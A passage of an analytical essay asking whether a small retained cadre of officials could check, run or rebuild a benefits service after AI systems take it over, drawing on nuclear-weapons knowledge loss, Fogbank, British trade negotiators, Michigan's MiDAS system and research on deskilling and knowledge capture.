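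The newcomers at Livermore had nearly perfect access to records. The United States founded the laboratory in 1952 as its second for weapon design, and staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Their first success came in March 1955.

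Inexperience is only part of the explanation, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The other national programmes whose histories are known all seem to have succeeded at their first test, and several of them had little or no contact with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

They add three more reservations. People who know that a task is possible will search with more confidence than the pioneers did. They may also find some of the tacit knowledge in other trades, and they may not need to repeat the elaborate route that existing programmes took. All three would help a government rebuild the benefits service, because it would know that people had once done the work, could recruit staff who assess medical evidence for private insurers, and could start with simpler rules than the old ones.

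Equipment can also make a skill easier to recover. Dennis recalls that when biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and newcomers now learn to use them.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which they welcome because it gives other countries time to notice that someone is rearming. In a benefits service, the same delay would leave people waiting longer for money.

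### When nobody could test the experts

In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that lasted three years. The laboratories stayed open and kept most of their designers, so the pause is a rare case of experts who stayed in their jobs but could no longer use nuclear tests to find their mistakes.

Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers came to trust their computer programs more during those years, especially after some senior people left. One remembered that young designers really believed the calculations once the "old timers" had gone. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect of ageing on the weapons, and the designers lost their confidence.

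These are recollections from decades later, by people who mostly wanted testing to continue, but the pattern is plausible. The designers still knew what they had known before, but they no longer found out when they were wrong, and the people most inclined to doubt the computer's results were leaving.

The laboratories had the same worry in 1993, when Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss a future without tests. One said it was frightening that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs. Another imagined a team noticing, 20 years later, that a stored weapon had changed in appearance, and phoning the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe. The speaker was sure someone would answer the phone, but wondered whether the team could rely on what they were told.

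In the benefits service, appeals provided some of the feedback that a nuclear test provides, because a judge could tell an assessor that she was wrong. A retained official whose opinions never reached a judge might stay just as confident while gradually having less reason to be.

### Why the knowledge may be both more and less fragile

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about designers. Benjamin Sims studied bargaining between designers and engineers at Los Alamos, and his account gave rise to the idea of transactional knowledge. He replied that MacKenzie and Spinardi's account makes the know-how seem more robust than it is in one way and more brittle in another.

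This knowledge is more fragile than they suggested because it is spread across so many specialties. A laboratory could keep all its designers and still be unable to produce a weapon if it had lost the engineers, or the habit of settling disputes with them. If ten specialties each had a 90 percent chance of surviving a long pause, independently of one another, the chance that all ten survived would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. These figures are invented, and real specialties tend to decline together when money runs out, but they show why protecting only the most admired profession is not enough.

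Sims also thought the knowledge less fragile, because it changes as people take on new work. Designers and engineers who maintain old weapons or study how they age still have to combine their methods and settle their differences. They don't do exactly what their predecessors did, but their predecessors' practices were always changing too. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, by contrast, can suggest a fixed stock of skill that drains away once design stops.

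This is encouraging for a cadre whose members work together. If an assessor, an investigator and an official who dealt with the courts worked jointly on unusual claims, they might keep the ability to reach a compromise even after the old rules had gone. Sims's argument would give little reason for hope if the ministry had each of them approve AI decisions separately. It is also unclear from the argument how similar the new work must be to the old. Maintaining a weapon overlaps with designing one, but the designers at Los Alamos in 1993 doubted that the overlap was enough.

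Whether an organisation can recover a lapsed skill also depends on what else it has lost. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using something, but the equipment, skills and institutions remain, so reversing the decision can be straightforward. In strong decline, so many of these have disappeared or become disconnected that reassembling them is very hard.

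Ritchie applies this to the American weapons complex in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest, nuclear careers in the armed services became less attractive, and the laboratories lost experienced people. No one had decided to give up the capability. On Ritchie's account, the state had to take concerted action to keep a weak decline from becoming a strong one. A ministry that had kept 12 officials might think it was safely in a weak decline while its training courses closed and its claim forms changed to suit the software.

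### Fogbank

One American plant, Y-12 in Tennessee, came close to strong decline. Its workers made Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some nuclear warheads, until around 1990. Managers then had most of the equipment taken apart. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish an ageing model.

GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. A small pilot plant had survived and could make test quantities.

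The agency knew that this was one of the biggest risks in the programme, and it had a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Practice at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because the agency moved the money to other programmes, and when it resumed in 2004, staff soon discovered that certain techniques made a large difference to quality. The agency had dropped the substitute early, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before.

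In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to have problems. The agency made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead still came a year late, in September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, including maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

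The Los Alamos laboratory later published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. Investigators found that the quality of the old material had depended on a feature of the process that the original makers didn't know mattered and had never documented, tested or deliberately controlled. An improvement in the new process had removed that feature. Once the investigators understood this, they could specify the feature, and later workers could monitor it.

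Almost no veterans were left, so Fogbank can't show how much a cadre would have restored, but the explanation lets us guess. A few of the original makers could have told the new team which steps used to give trouble, and might have recognised a bad batch sooner, but they could not have named the feature that mattered. They might have helped most by insisting that the team do everything the old way, even though they couldn't have explained why, provided the team listened.

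The case is therefore poor evidence that the plant's know-how existed only in the group. In Harry Collins's terms it was unrecognised knowledge, as when early laser builders copied short wires without realising that the length was important. Neither individual workers nor the workforce as a whole knew about the crucial feature until the investigators discovered it, and then one person could have written it down. The newcomers ended up knowing more about this feature than the people they had replaced.

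A benefits service could lose know-how in the same way. When clerks put a neighbour's letter at the front of a file, assessors might take it as a cue to ring the family doctor. New software might then sort the documents by date, which would look like an improvement but would remove the cue. Twelve retained officials would probably notice that decisions had got worse, but they might not be able to explain why.

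People still disagree about what the agency had lost. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the task. It described the new material as at least as good as the old. The Center argued elsewhere that the auditors had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Nukewatch, which monitors the weapons laboratories, concluded in *Curating the Stockpile* that the agency had only needed to give the work some priority.

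All of them had something at stake. The agency was defending its competence, supporters of new warheads had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to replace the old ones, and Nukewatch hoped to refute those supporters. GAO gives some support to both explanations. It states that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make the material, but also that the factory's delay was almost exactly as long as the whole programme's. With another year, the new team would have had just as much to learn but might have learned it before anyone was waiting for warheads, so management largely determined how much harm the lost knowledge did.

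### British trade negotiators

When Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, it handed its trade negotiations to the European Commission and gave up the skill of conducting them. It needed its own negotiators again after voting to leave the European Union in 2016, more than 40 years later. By then, hardly anyone who had negotiated for Britain before 1973 could still have been at work.

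Britain still had some expertise in trade negotiations. British officials had helped to shape the Commission's positions throughout, and some British people had worked for the Commission. They knew trade law, British industries and how negotiations ran, but very few had led one. Estimates in 2016 put the number of experienced negotiators in the British government at a few dozen at most, while the Commission had several hundred trade officials.

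The government created a trade department that July and expanded its trade policy staff to several hundred over the next few years. It also hired from abroad. Crawford Falconer, who had represented New Zealand at the World Trade Organization, became its chief adviser on negotiations in 2017.

At first the new staff mostly worked on agreements that carried over the terms Britain already had as an EU member. This let them practise negotiating with real counterparts from an existing text. The first agreement Britain negotiated from scratch was with Australia, signed in December 2021. A year later George Eustice, who had been in the cabinet at the time, told parliament that it was not a very good deal for Britain. He put much of the blame on the trade secretary's decision to set a deadline, which had weakened Britain's bargaining position.

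The disputed Australian agreement doesn't prove that Britain had forgotten how to negotiate. A minister in a hurry can spoil the work of excellent negotiators, and the government also wanted an agreement for political reasons. One deal is not enough evidence to separate these causes. Britain did acquire a working negotiating service within about five years, though there is no good measure of how it compared with the Commission's.

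Britain had an advantage that a government automating its benefits services might lack. Other countries had gone on negotiating, so Britain could hire people with recent practice, and each negotiation put its new officials opposite people who knew the work. If most governments automated their benefits services at about the same time, there might be no foreign assessors to recruit. Even if there were, they would know how to weigh medical evidence, but not what a British judge would accept. The retained officials might be more useful for that kind of local knowledge than a much larger number of skilled outsiders.

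### A fraud system in Michigan

The case most similar to the benefits service comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency used it to decide many suspected fraud cases without human review. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong.

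The agency had never stopped handling claims, so it still had people who knew unemployment law. When told to review a file, they could evidently tell that a claimant had been honest. This is some evidence that people can check an automated system's past decisions, even large numbers of them.

It is weak evidence for anything more. When more than nine in ten accusations are false, a reviewer doesn't need much skill to find mistakes, whereas a better system would make fewer and subtler errors. The review also came after claimants had already lost money. It also doesn't show whether the staff could have investigated new cases of fraud as quickly as they once did. The agency's main failure was letting bad software issue accusations without supervision, and more tacit knowledge would not have helped while nobody was using it.

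### How much of the trouble was missing know-how?

Each of these organisations got its lost skill back or acquired something that did the same job, although this took years in the weapons programmes and at the trade department. A government that kept no experts could probably rebuild a benefits service eventually. The better argument for keeping a cadre is that it might shorten the rebuilding by some years, though the record doesn't show how many.

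Money and management account for much of the delay. The Soviet and British weapons programmes needed new industries, the Fogbank factory opened late, and British negotiators had to meet a political deadline. In Michigan the software was at fault. Fogbank is the only case in which investigators traced part of the trouble to a specific fact that nobody had known, and it is also the case veterans could have explained least. Livermore's early failures look more like the result of inexperience, but they also reflect a decision to try something new.

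At Los Alamos and in the Fogbank programme, people also expected the work to be easier than it was. Nobody had designed an atomic weapon before Los Alamos opened, yet the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the design would be easy once the material was available. The managers of the Fogbank programme had more reason for confidence, since their agency had made Fogbank within living memory, but they also had a written warning. In a report on the lessons from refurbishing an earlier warhead, quoted by GAO, the agency had advised staff to demonstrate their processes early and often, and noted that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

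## Could retained officials check, run or rebuild a service that AI systems perform?

A ministry that kept 12 of its 400 benefits officials would have more reason than the Fogbank managers to think it could do the work again, because some of the people who used to do it would still be there. Its success would depend on whether it needed them to check, run or rebuild the service, and on how long they had been away from ordinary claims.

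The table gives a rough judgement for each job and each kind of know-how, based on the assumption that the 12 spend their days reading decisions by AI systems, decide no claims themselves and get no new colleagues. Nobody has followed a group like this for ten years, so the later entries are guesses.

| Job | When | Relational | Somatic | Collective | Group-held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | At first | Most of it, for the specialisms they came from | A quick eye for an odd file | Current standards of what is acceptable | Only what passes between the 12 |
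| Checking | After ten years | Many facts about hospitals and forms that have since changed | A slower and less reliable eye | Up-to-date manners, but old standards for claims | New habits of the 12, fitted to checking |
| Running | At first | Enough for the work they know | Nearly their old speed | Good sense about which claims cannot wait | A few working partnerships, if the ministry kept both partners |
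| Running | After ten years | Shortcuts through offices that may have closed | Slow, clumsy work at first | Judgement that doctors and judges would need to correct | Almost nothing of the old service |
| Rebuilding | At first | Most of it, once beginners' mistakes remind them | Skills they can show, though recruits must practise | The ability to correct recruits by current standards | Each member's own side of the old arrangements |
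| Rebuilding | After ten years | Less, because some of the 12 will have retired | More ability to recognise good work than to demonstrate it | A clear memory of good work by the old standard | Stories about the old teams, while recruits form new ones |

### Checking decisions they no longer make

Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk and judge competently in a specialty without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for years. Collins and Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

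Collins tested the idea on himself in 2006, after about three decades studying gravitational-wave physicists. He and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared the answers. Seven of the nine could not tell who was the physicist, and two picked Collins. In related experiments, colour-blind people could usually pass as having normal colour vision when a judge questioned them in writing, but people without perfect pitch were easy to catch when they pretended to have it. Collins and Evans explain the difference by immersion. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colours, whereas few people spend much time with anyone who talks about having perfect pitch.

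If 12 officials have to check the work of 40 specialisms, these results suggest that some of them could judge work they have only discussed with colleagues. But Collins only had to talk like a physicist, whereas checking work is closer to finding the fault in a detector.

Interactional expertise also depends on having practitioners to talk to. Once AI systems decided all the claims, the cadre could still keep up with medicine and law by talking to doctors and judges, but nobody outside the cadre would weigh claims by hand. The officials would read the systems' explanations all day, and might become fluent in the systems' way of describing a claim and stop noticing what it omitted. Collins and Evans's experiments did not follow people who had lost touch with a community, so they can't show how quickly this would happen.

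Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about how individual skill changes when experts work with AI. Their study of deskilling, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the live video. After it arrived, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before it arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

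The drop might have other causes, because the study was observational and the two groups contained different patients. The doctors also seem to have become busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. The study covers 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with the tool, against 795 in the earlier one. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived, so something besides their unaided skill had probably changed.

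The study is still a warning for a ministry, because these doctors continued to perform every colonoscopy themselves and did nearly half of the procedures without help, while members of the cadre would do no unaided work. However, a doctor has to spot a growth on a moving picture, whereas an official can take her time over a file. The study also measured what individual doctors found, so it provides no evidence about know-how held by a group.

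A reliable system also makes checking harder because officials rarely see an error. Suppose the system decides 99 percent of claims correctly and an official reads 30 decisions a day. She would see one or two wrong decisions in a working week. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 99 percent of the time, and she would hear about her mistakes only when claimants appealed. The Michigan reviewers had a much easier task, because most of the decisions they saw were wrong. A ministry could test what its officials still notice by mixing old files with known errors into their work.

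Checking individual files is also a poor way to detect drift, such as a growing tendency to refuse people with one illness. Software can count refusals by illness, but somebody has to decide whether a change in the count reflects a mistake. The official whom charity advisers used to ring about strange refusals has probably left, so the ministry would need to give the advisers a new contact.

The retained officials could probably catch obvious errors for many years. They would lose the ability to catch subtle ones sooner, and other people might notice the loss before they did.

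### Running part of the service by hand

If the systems failed in the eighth year and nobody knew when they would be back, twelve people working at the old pace could decide about 3 percent of the claims that 400 used to decide. They would probably manage fewer, because they would be out of practice and the old pace depended on colleagues who would be gone.

The assessor could still read a medical report, but no clerk would have put the important letter at the front of the file. The cadre might have only one fraud investigator, who would receive every doubtful claim. The claim form, redesigned for software, might leave out the claimant's account of an ordinary day, which the assessor used to read first.

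Other organisations would have adapted to the AI systems too. Hospitals might send diagnostic codes instead of letters. Family doctors might have stopped describing their patients at length because no person read the descriptions, and charities might be using software to word each application in the way most likely to succeed. The courts might expect appeal files in a format that only the AI system could produce. These changes would all have been sensible at the time, and nobody could reverse them in a week. An official who remembered whom to ring at a difficult hospital might find that the hospital had closed that office years ago.

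Drills would help prevent this only if they included real hospitals. If the cadre practised every year on old paper files, it might perform well each time and still be unable to get a medical report from a hospital.

Twelve people could, however, run a much simpler service. They could keep paying everyone already receiving the benefit, make flat-rate interim payments to new claimants who appeared to qualify, and put off disputed claims until the systems returned. They would need legal authority to do this, a way of sending money that did not depend on the failed systems, and a budget for mistaken payments. The old know-how would matter mainly for exceptions, such as noticing from a few lines on a form that someone was about to leave hospital with no money and nowhere to live.

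An emergency service like this might be tolerable for some weeks. After a year, it would be paying many people who had recovered, and claimants with disputed cases would still be waiting.

### Rebuilding with the cadre as teachers

A cadre of retained officials makes most sense for rebuilding a service. Its members would be teaching, so they wouldn't have to be fast. They also wouldn't have to remember everything the old group could do together, because recruits who work side by side on real claims will develop their own cues and compromises, as Edwin Hutchins's navigators did when their equipment failed.

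Recruits would find it much harder to judge for themselves whether their decisions were good. Someone who has never seen a well-reasoned refusal may assume that a long one is well reasoned. Veterans remember which decisions survived an appeal, how many small errors the service used to tolerate, and which shortcuts caused trouble two years later. Their sense of what makes a good decision is useful even if it is a little out of date, because judges and doctors can correct it once people are making decisions again.

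A few teachers can also train a large workforce quickly. If each of the 12 trained four recruits over two years, and everyone in the service then did the same every two years, the service would have 60 people after two years, 300 after four and 1,500 after six, passing its old size of 400 during the third round. Real training would be slower because some recruits would leave, some veterans would teach badly, and later recruits would learn the veterans' standards secondhand. The 12 could never do the work of 400 people themselves, but they could plausibly start rebuilding a workforce of that size.

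All this assumes that the government hires recruits. The nearest real counterparts to the invented assessors are the claims examiners at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), who decide veterans' disability claims. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports, from government personnel data, that about 2,600 examiners had left since January 2025 and that the department had hired 19. It normally hires about 1,000 between January and August of a single year. Whatever the reason, the remaining examiners had hardly any beginners to teach.

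An employer can also end up in this position without meaning to. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, masking, AI output looks so much like people's work that managers believe they have replaced the ability behind it, and they hire fewer beginners. In the second, erosion, the organisation gradually loses its tacit knowledge and means of training successors. The paper synthesises other research, much of it about software development, and doesn't measure erosion in any public service. The mechanism is still plausible for a benefits ministry, where managers would see claims paid on time every week and have no obvious reason to recruit.

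Late hiring disrupts a service even when people have never stopped doing the work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, lost 4,566 customer service representatives through a resignation scheme, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The replacement gap* (2026). It was allowed to replace many of them but missed its hiring goals, partly because of a government shutdown and new vetting rules. Some new staff had not finished training when the 2026 tax season began. On the agency's most popular telephone line, representatives answered 31 percent of calls, down from 46 percent a year earlier, and the average wait rose from 26 to 45 minutes. The IRS still had experienced staff and plenty of real callers for recruits to practise on, whereas a ministry rebuilding after ten years of automation would have far fewer experienced staff.

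Recruits would also need cases to learn from. Old files are useful because the service knows which decisions survived an appeal. But each file already contains the evidence that an official thought to ask for, so recruits would get no practice in noticing that something was missing, the skill the assessor used when phoning a doctor's surgery about a short letter. The law and medical practice would also have changed since the service closed those files.

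The AI systems' recent decisions would be plentiful and more current. But recruits who studied them would mostly learn to decide as the systems did, which would be a problem if the government had withdrawn the systems for deciding badly.

Recruits would learn most from handling live claims, but beginners are slow and make mistakes, which would hurt claimants. As long as the systems worked, a minister would have to explain why some sick people were waiting longer so that officials could practise. After a failure there would be plenty of live claims, but the 12 would have little time to supervise anyone.

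### The American rule on critical functions

The United States already has a rule about the expertise that a government agency must keep when contractors do its work. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), which sets policy for government purchasing, issued it in 2011 as Policy Letter 11-01. OFPP defines a critical function as one that an agency needs to carry out and stay in control of its mission. Contractors may perform critical functions, but the agency must keep "sufficient internal capability".

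OFPP's requirements touch all three of the jobs that a cadre might do:

- **Checking:** Officials must be able to evaluate a contractor's work independently and consider alternatives. OFPP warns that their approval cannot be a "rubber stamp" that depends entirely on the contractor's superior knowledge.
- **Running:** If the contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue critical operations with its own staff, another contractor or both.
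- **Rebuilding:** Agencies must reserve enough work for their own employees to build skills and retain institutional knowledge.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet for a service that has automated everything, because it implies that people keep know-how by using it. Twelve officials who only read finished decisions might not meet it. The requirement about default is easier, since an agency could arrange for a second contractor. A ministry could likewise line up a second AI supplier without keeping anyone who could decide a claim.

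OFPP separately bars contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions", including value judgements about people's entitlements. A company could therefore prepare a benefit decision, but an official would have to make it. It is unclear how this rule applies to AI, because an agency that buys a system from a company has a contractor, but an agency that builds and operates its own may not. Officials could lose as much skill in either case.

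The rule has other weaknesses. OFPP set no minimum number of staff. It also declined to list critical functions, because they differ between agencies and change over time. Nobody can use the letter to challenge an agency in court.

The letter survived the first stage of a large rewrite of federal purchasing rules. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (April 2026), Manning, a senior purchasing official at the Office of Personnel Management (the government's human resources agency), listed it among the requirements that the interim rules on planning purchases keep. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that formal proposals followed in June. These would move the text on inherently governmental functions to the rules on service contracts, and Wiley expected final rules to take effect before the end of the year.

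*FAR Overhaul*, the interim text for service contracts, requires agencies to assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors who take on inherently governmental work. The passage does not mention critical functions, so an agency would still have to consult the policy letter to find out how much expertise to keep for those.

### Fewer officials to keep in the loop

Haddad counted about 317,000 permanent employees who left American agencies in 2025, more than twice the usual number, while hiring fell by half. *'Dumbsizing'* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026), whose count is not limited to permanent staff, puts the net loss between January 2025 and August 2026 at about 280,000 people, or 12.1 percent.

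Many of them left through the deferred resignation programme, which offered most federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Moynihan and colleagues point out that the scheme did not try to distinguish good performers from bad ones, and that people with marketable skills had the most reason to accept. A ministry that offered all its officials the same terms and kept the last 12 as its cadre could end up with the people who had the fewest other options.

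Agencies have since refilled some of the jobs. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation that studies the federal workforce, matched 20,557 of those who left to new employees in the same occupation and part of an agency. The new employees started, on average, 1.4 grades lower on the government's pay scale. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* that OPM disputed the analysis and said it also showed that agencies had not replaced around 85 percent of the leavers. OPM meant this as a defence of the programme, but it also means that most leavers had no successor who could have learned the job.

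The Department of Agriculture was preparing for further departures in August 2026 because it planned to relocate offices. It had not studied how many people would leave because of the moves, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026) in *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*.

Two months later Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the same department, told a conference in Washington that it was "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to oversee an AI system's tasks as it works. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that he blamed a lack of staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to people, but only if the tools had minimal privileges and the agency had good risk management, a well-analysed network and continuous monitoring. He also wanted more regulation of AI.

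Rojas was talking about IT, where a monitoring tool can often detect that a program has accessed something it shouldn't. It is harder to detect when a benefits system has misjudged a doctor's letter. But he had a point about staff numbers. If an agency has too few people to read what they approve, their signatures give the public false assurance, and it may be more honest to admit that nobody is checking each decision.

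At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued instead for keeping humans in the loop. He said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. His argument is about responsibility, but an official can be responsible for a decision without being able to tell whether it is right.

Most of the other officials Will quoted talked about managing AI. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health described a system for applying policies and financial controls to AI tools, and Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said governance had to be active. Gray Barrett said new diplomats at the State Department learn from the start which tools to use and how not to use them. Bill Watkins said the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that had to relearn how to make Fogbank, uses only specific models and monitors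 them continuously.

These measures could reveal that a system had gone wrong, but an agency would still need people who could respond. Rojas assumed a shortage of such people and looked for a form of oversight that would work without them. Under OFPP's policy, an agency that is losing control of a critical function because it relies too heavily on contractors should draw up a plan to hire or develop its own staff.

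## Could records or the AI systems themselves hold the missing know-how?

Twelve officials would not have to remember everything that 400 once knew if files, recorded interviews or the AI systems could hold the rest. This is a serious objection to pessimism about a small cadre. It is stronger now than when Harry Collins published his classification in 2010, because software can learn from examples of skilled work even when nobody has explained how the work is done.

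### Learning from what experts do

Relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't, is the easiest kind to capture. Before staff leave, a service can interview them and keep a log of unusual cases with the reasons for each decision. Asking 400 officials about 100 old cases each, at ten minutes a case, would take one human interviewer roughly 6,700 hours, or about four years of work. A language model could conduct the interviews instead. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that used models to gather knowledge from employees in this way.

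Interviews still collect only what people manage to say. Cho and colleagues tested a way around this, using 700 tutoring conversations in which a young pupil had just made a mistake in maths. For each one, an expert tutor had written the reply they would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their method into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to work out how the experts think. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths replied to pupils' mistakes, some with the experts' three steps as a guide, some with guidance from the model, and some with no guidance.

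On a ten-point scale, people without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, and people given the experts' own steps scored 0.43 below. People given guidance written by GPT-4o did about as well as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote its guidance without seeing the conversations, the guidance helped no more than the experts' steps did, so the added benefit came from what the experts had done. However, GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its guidance did better than the experts' steps mainly because the replies had a more caring tone. The difference in how useful the replies were to pupils was not statistically significant.

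A benefits service could try the same method. The assessor who phoned a surgery about a short letter could not say what had bothered her. A model that compared the letters she queried with the thousands she accepted might identify what it was, if the service had kept the letters and logged the calls. An ordinary case file would include her decision, but perhaps not the call.

In *Academia x Industry*, an opinion paper on chip design, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations must capture this know-how early. In the past, when an engineer left, her colleagues had already picked up fragments of her know-how through reviews and mentoring. They think that once AI does the work, anything nobody recorded in a form AI can use will be lost completely, and no better model will recover it. This is probably too strong, since investigators in the Fogbank programme discovered, at considerable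 expense, a crucial fact that nobody had ever recorded.

### What workers kept when the tool failed

AI can also spread know-how from one worker to another. In *Generative AI at Work* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who provided customer support for a large software company. An AI tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies based on their chats with customers, which they could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not.

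With the tool, workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, and newcomers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as people with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers hardly gained, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Less skilled workers began to write more like the best workers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool had learned the best workers' habits and passed them on.

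The tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, so the researchers could see whether workers had learned from it. During these outages, workers finished their chats in 15 to 25 percent less time than before they had the tool. The benefit was small after one month with the tool and larger after three. It appeared among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but those who had often ignored them were no faster than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people learned by trying a suggestion and watching how the customer reacted.

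Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and customers may have had different problems during them. The researchers could also measure only how fast workers were during an outage, not whether they solved the customer's problem. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), by contrast, cites early evidence that workers can perform a task with generative AI without retaining knowledge of it. Both findings could be right if people learn from AI only when they stay closely involved in the work. The support workers held every conversation themselves, whereas officials who read finished decisions would seldom see how a claimant or doctor reacted and so would have less chance to learn.

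### Archives for an office's know-how

Several developers have designed systems to store workplace know-how. In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes one for companies whose staff work with AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a memory of its user's decisions and the reasons for them, and colleagues' assistants can search the parts the user agrees to share. An employee could then use a solution that a colleague she has never met found three months earlier. The software also automatically updates a directory of who knows what, a task that busy people tend to abandon, so it could serve some of the functions of transactive memory.

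Sundaresan adopts Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and claims only to approximate the relational kind. Sundaresan's prototype passed nine tests, but they ran on a single computer with invented data and no real users. It would also work poorly when staff are leaving, because each person's knowledge stays in their own store, which colleagues cannot reach when it is offline. A central archive would remain after they left, but Sundaresan suspects that staff might contribute less to an archive their employer could search.

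Engineers at Yahoo already use 87 "skills", which *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes as packages of institutional knowledge for AI agents and the people who work with them. Each skill sets out what to do, which tools to use and which rules apply. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal also cites research in which poorly organised instructions made AI agents less likely to complete their tasks and raised costs by more than 20 percent, so a service could do harm by feeding every old memo to its software.

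Neither Sundaresan nor Bakal measured how well a group performed. To test whether an archive could make up for missing colleagues, someone would have to give it to a new team after the old one had left, then compare that team's work with that of a similar team without the archive.

### Tacit knowledge in machines

An archive may not need to be readable at all. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, argue that AI systems learn things from data that nobody can spell out, and that these systems therefore have tacit knowledge of their own. Unlike a person's tacit knowledge, it is easy to copy, because a company can install the same model in many places. (Chatterji is the chief economist of OpenAI, which sells such models, though the company did not support the paper.)

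Their model extends one from 1991 by Ikujiro Nonaka, who described innovation as a cycle in which people put tacit knowledge into words and others absorb it through practice. Chatterji and colleagues add five movements of knowledge:

- **Encoding:** An organisation trains a system on its documents and data.
- **Embedding:** Experts shape the system through their choices, ratings and corrections.
- **Extraction:** The system produces proposals that people can examine and test.
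- **Assimilation:** People who work with these proposals for long enough begin to notice and expect different things.
- **Machine transfer:** Developers copy what one system has learned into another.

Their example is NotCo, a company that makes plant-based food with an AI system called Giuseppe. An early recipe for imitation milk contained dill, and the milk came out green. Chefs and food scientists tasted and corrected later recipes, and the system eventually led them to an unlikely combination of pineapple and cabbage, which went into a commercial product.

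The idea fits the referral threshold in the benefits service well. No official could have stated the threshold, but a model could learn it from ten years of referrals and a record of which ones the investigators sent back. That counts against any argument that group-held know-how must vanish with the group. However, the model would learn a threshold suited to the frauds of those years, and it would not give officials the skill to settle a new dispute about where the threshold should be.

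Chatterji and colleagues also assume that people keep working alongside the system. They stress that an organisation's members must supply its context and ideals, because an AI model starts without them. At NotCo, for example, more than 20 chefs and food scientists were testing over 100 recipes a month. A ministry that had let its staff go would have few experts to correct the system and hardly anyone practising with its proposals. In the economic model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices accept lower wages in return for learning from experts, and AI may remove the entry-level jobs in which the next generation would learn.

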